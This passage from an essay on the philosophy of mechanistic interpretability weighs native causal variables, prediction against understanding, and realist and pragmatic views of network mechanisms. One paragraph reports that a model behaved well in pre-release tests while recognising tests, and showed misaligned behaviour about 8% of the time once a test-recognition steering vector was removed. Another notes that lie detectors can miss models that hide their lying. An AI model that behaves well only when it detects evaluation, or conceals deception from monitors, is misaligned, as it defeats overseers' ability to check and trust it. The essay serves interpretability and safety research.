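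They also see a link with compression. People prefer to propose short, general algorithms, and there is evidence that both people and neural networks tend to learn such solutions. If so, a short algorithm is more likely to match what the network learned. But the two-judgement description of the all-at-once circuit is also short, so brevity can't be enough.

The argument seems right about why an unrestricted map fails. Its weak point is that we have no definition of "native" that would let us check whether a variable is native before using it to predict. Linearity is one possible sign. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable in a large pretrained language model that needs a non-linear map, although small recurrent networks have some. But parasite features can pass with linear maps too. Ablation and the two-dimensional subspace check are further signs, but none of the three is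 conclusive.

A pattern can also be useful for prediction without playing a causal role. Li and colleagues used attention heads to predict which rule their networks would follow, even though those heads did not help carry out the rule. The heads may well have been part of how the networks learned. If that is enough to support a prediction, then predictions can rely on how a system learns rather than how it works, and it would be helpful to know which.

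### Whether accuracy and readability conflict

Chirimuuta believes that prediction and understanding often compete. One of her examples is motor cortex decoding, in which researchers try to work out an intended movement from the activity of brain cells. For nearly three decades they used a method that adds up the cells' preferred directions, weighting each by the cell's firing rate. If a cell that prefers "down" has a weight of 8 and a cell that prefers "left" has a weight of 3, the decoded movement is mostly down and slightly left. It is easy to see that the movement would shift further left if the "left" cell fired more.

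The method relies on false assumptions, for example that the cells' preferred directions are evenly spread. Recurrent networks now decode movements faster and more accurately, but researchers can't describe how the movement depends on the activity as they can with this method. Research on vision followed a similar course. Simple models predict how cells respond to dots and bars but do badly on natural images. A convolutional network trained only on responses to visual noise predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well.

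She thinks better tools for inspecting networks would not remove the conflict. Even written out, the function that such a network computes would have so many terms and be so nonlinear that reading it would give little sense of what happens when something changes. She concludes that simplified and partly false models can provide understanding because they reduce nature to a size that people can manage. She therefore objects to some neuroscientists' proposal to redefine understanding as the ability to predict and control.

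The networks Chirimuuta discusses are models of something else, whereas interpretability researchers study the network itself. The weights already give them a perfectly accurate model, so for them the conflict is over how much accuracy they lose by making the description readable. Bushnaq and colleagues lost a fair amount when they kept only the important parts of a language model. The named variable in the equality network, by contrast, is readable and matches the network almost perfectly. Chirimuuta expects the conflict where a system has many non-linear dependencies and people want predictions outside the laboratory, though she doesn't claim it is universal. A language model in use fits that description well.

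Geiger, Harding and Icard give a reason to prefer a slightly false description to a more accurate one. Suppose the equality network gives a wrong answer whenever a certain pair of different objects comes up. We could write the exception into the algorithm and match the network exactly, but that description would leave no error to explain. If we keep the simpler algorithm, we can explain the error by saying that the network wrongly treats the two objects as equal.

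### What different readers want from a mechanism

An instrumentalist, who values a theory for its predictions, may already be satisfied with the unnamed direction. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that an explanation provides understanding by showing that an event was to be expected. On that view, a network that accurately predicts the activity of brain cells lacks only a subjective feeling of understanding. Chirimuuta replies that we would then know what to expect but not why.

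Instrumentalists may disagree with Geiger, Harding and Icard less than it seems. An instrumentalist who wants good predictions about new tasks and further training has the same reason they do to look for variables native to the system. But that reason disappears if the predictions only have to cover familiar inputs.

Realists want the mechanism that the network really has, even if another description predicts equally well. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, find this attitude behind phrases such as "ground truth" features and "carving neural networks at their joints". They think it leads researchers to see problems where there may be none. For example, larger sparse autoencoders often split one feature into several finer ones, which is a problem if there is one correct list of features. Biologists, however, study both cells and the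 molecules inside them without seeing a conflict. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

That standard is strict enough to exclude the carry signal as an account of how Llama adds. Realists can fairly answer that two descriptions which agree on every test so far may disagree on the next one, so it is worth continuing to look for a difference. It is harder to say whether only one description would remain in the end, given how many explanations Méloux and colleagues found for networks with a handful of units.

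Researchers who take a pragmatic approach to interpretability judge their work by its usefulness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and began to measure its progress on concrete tasks. The paper's leading example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests before release but had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for recognising tests, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. They could do this without knowing how the model recognises a test.

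The team's results also give reason to doubt that readable parts predict better. Classifiers built from a few sparse autoencoder features mostly did not hold up better on unfamiliar inputs, although Nanda and colleagues had expected them to because people can interpret the features. They still accept understanding as a goal, but they want researchers to test it by deriving predictions that could fail. They also warn that a concrete task can be a poor stand-in for the real aim. For example, a lie detector might do well on a benchmark by catching models that say in their reasoning that they are lying, but miss models that don't.

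By this standard, an unnamed direction is worth having if it works on a task that resembles its intended use. As with the politeness vector, success on that task is less reassuring when nobody can keep checking the results.

Some approaches don't require a human to read the explanation. The Alignment Research Center's mechanistic estimates use explanations written for an algorithm. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training specialised, superhuman assistants to interpret other models. Such an assistant could read the unnamed direction, find which inputs activate it and answer our what-if questions in plain language.

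That may be all someone needs to monitor a model. The tests also become easier to run, because a program can answer thousands of questions and we can score its answers against the network's actual behaviour. But we would be trusting the assistant on every question we hadn't checked, and it would also be a large trained network. As with the unrestricted map, we would only have moved the part we can't read. Before relying on the assistant's answers about unfamiliar inputs, we would want to know when it goes wrong, just as we did with the first network.
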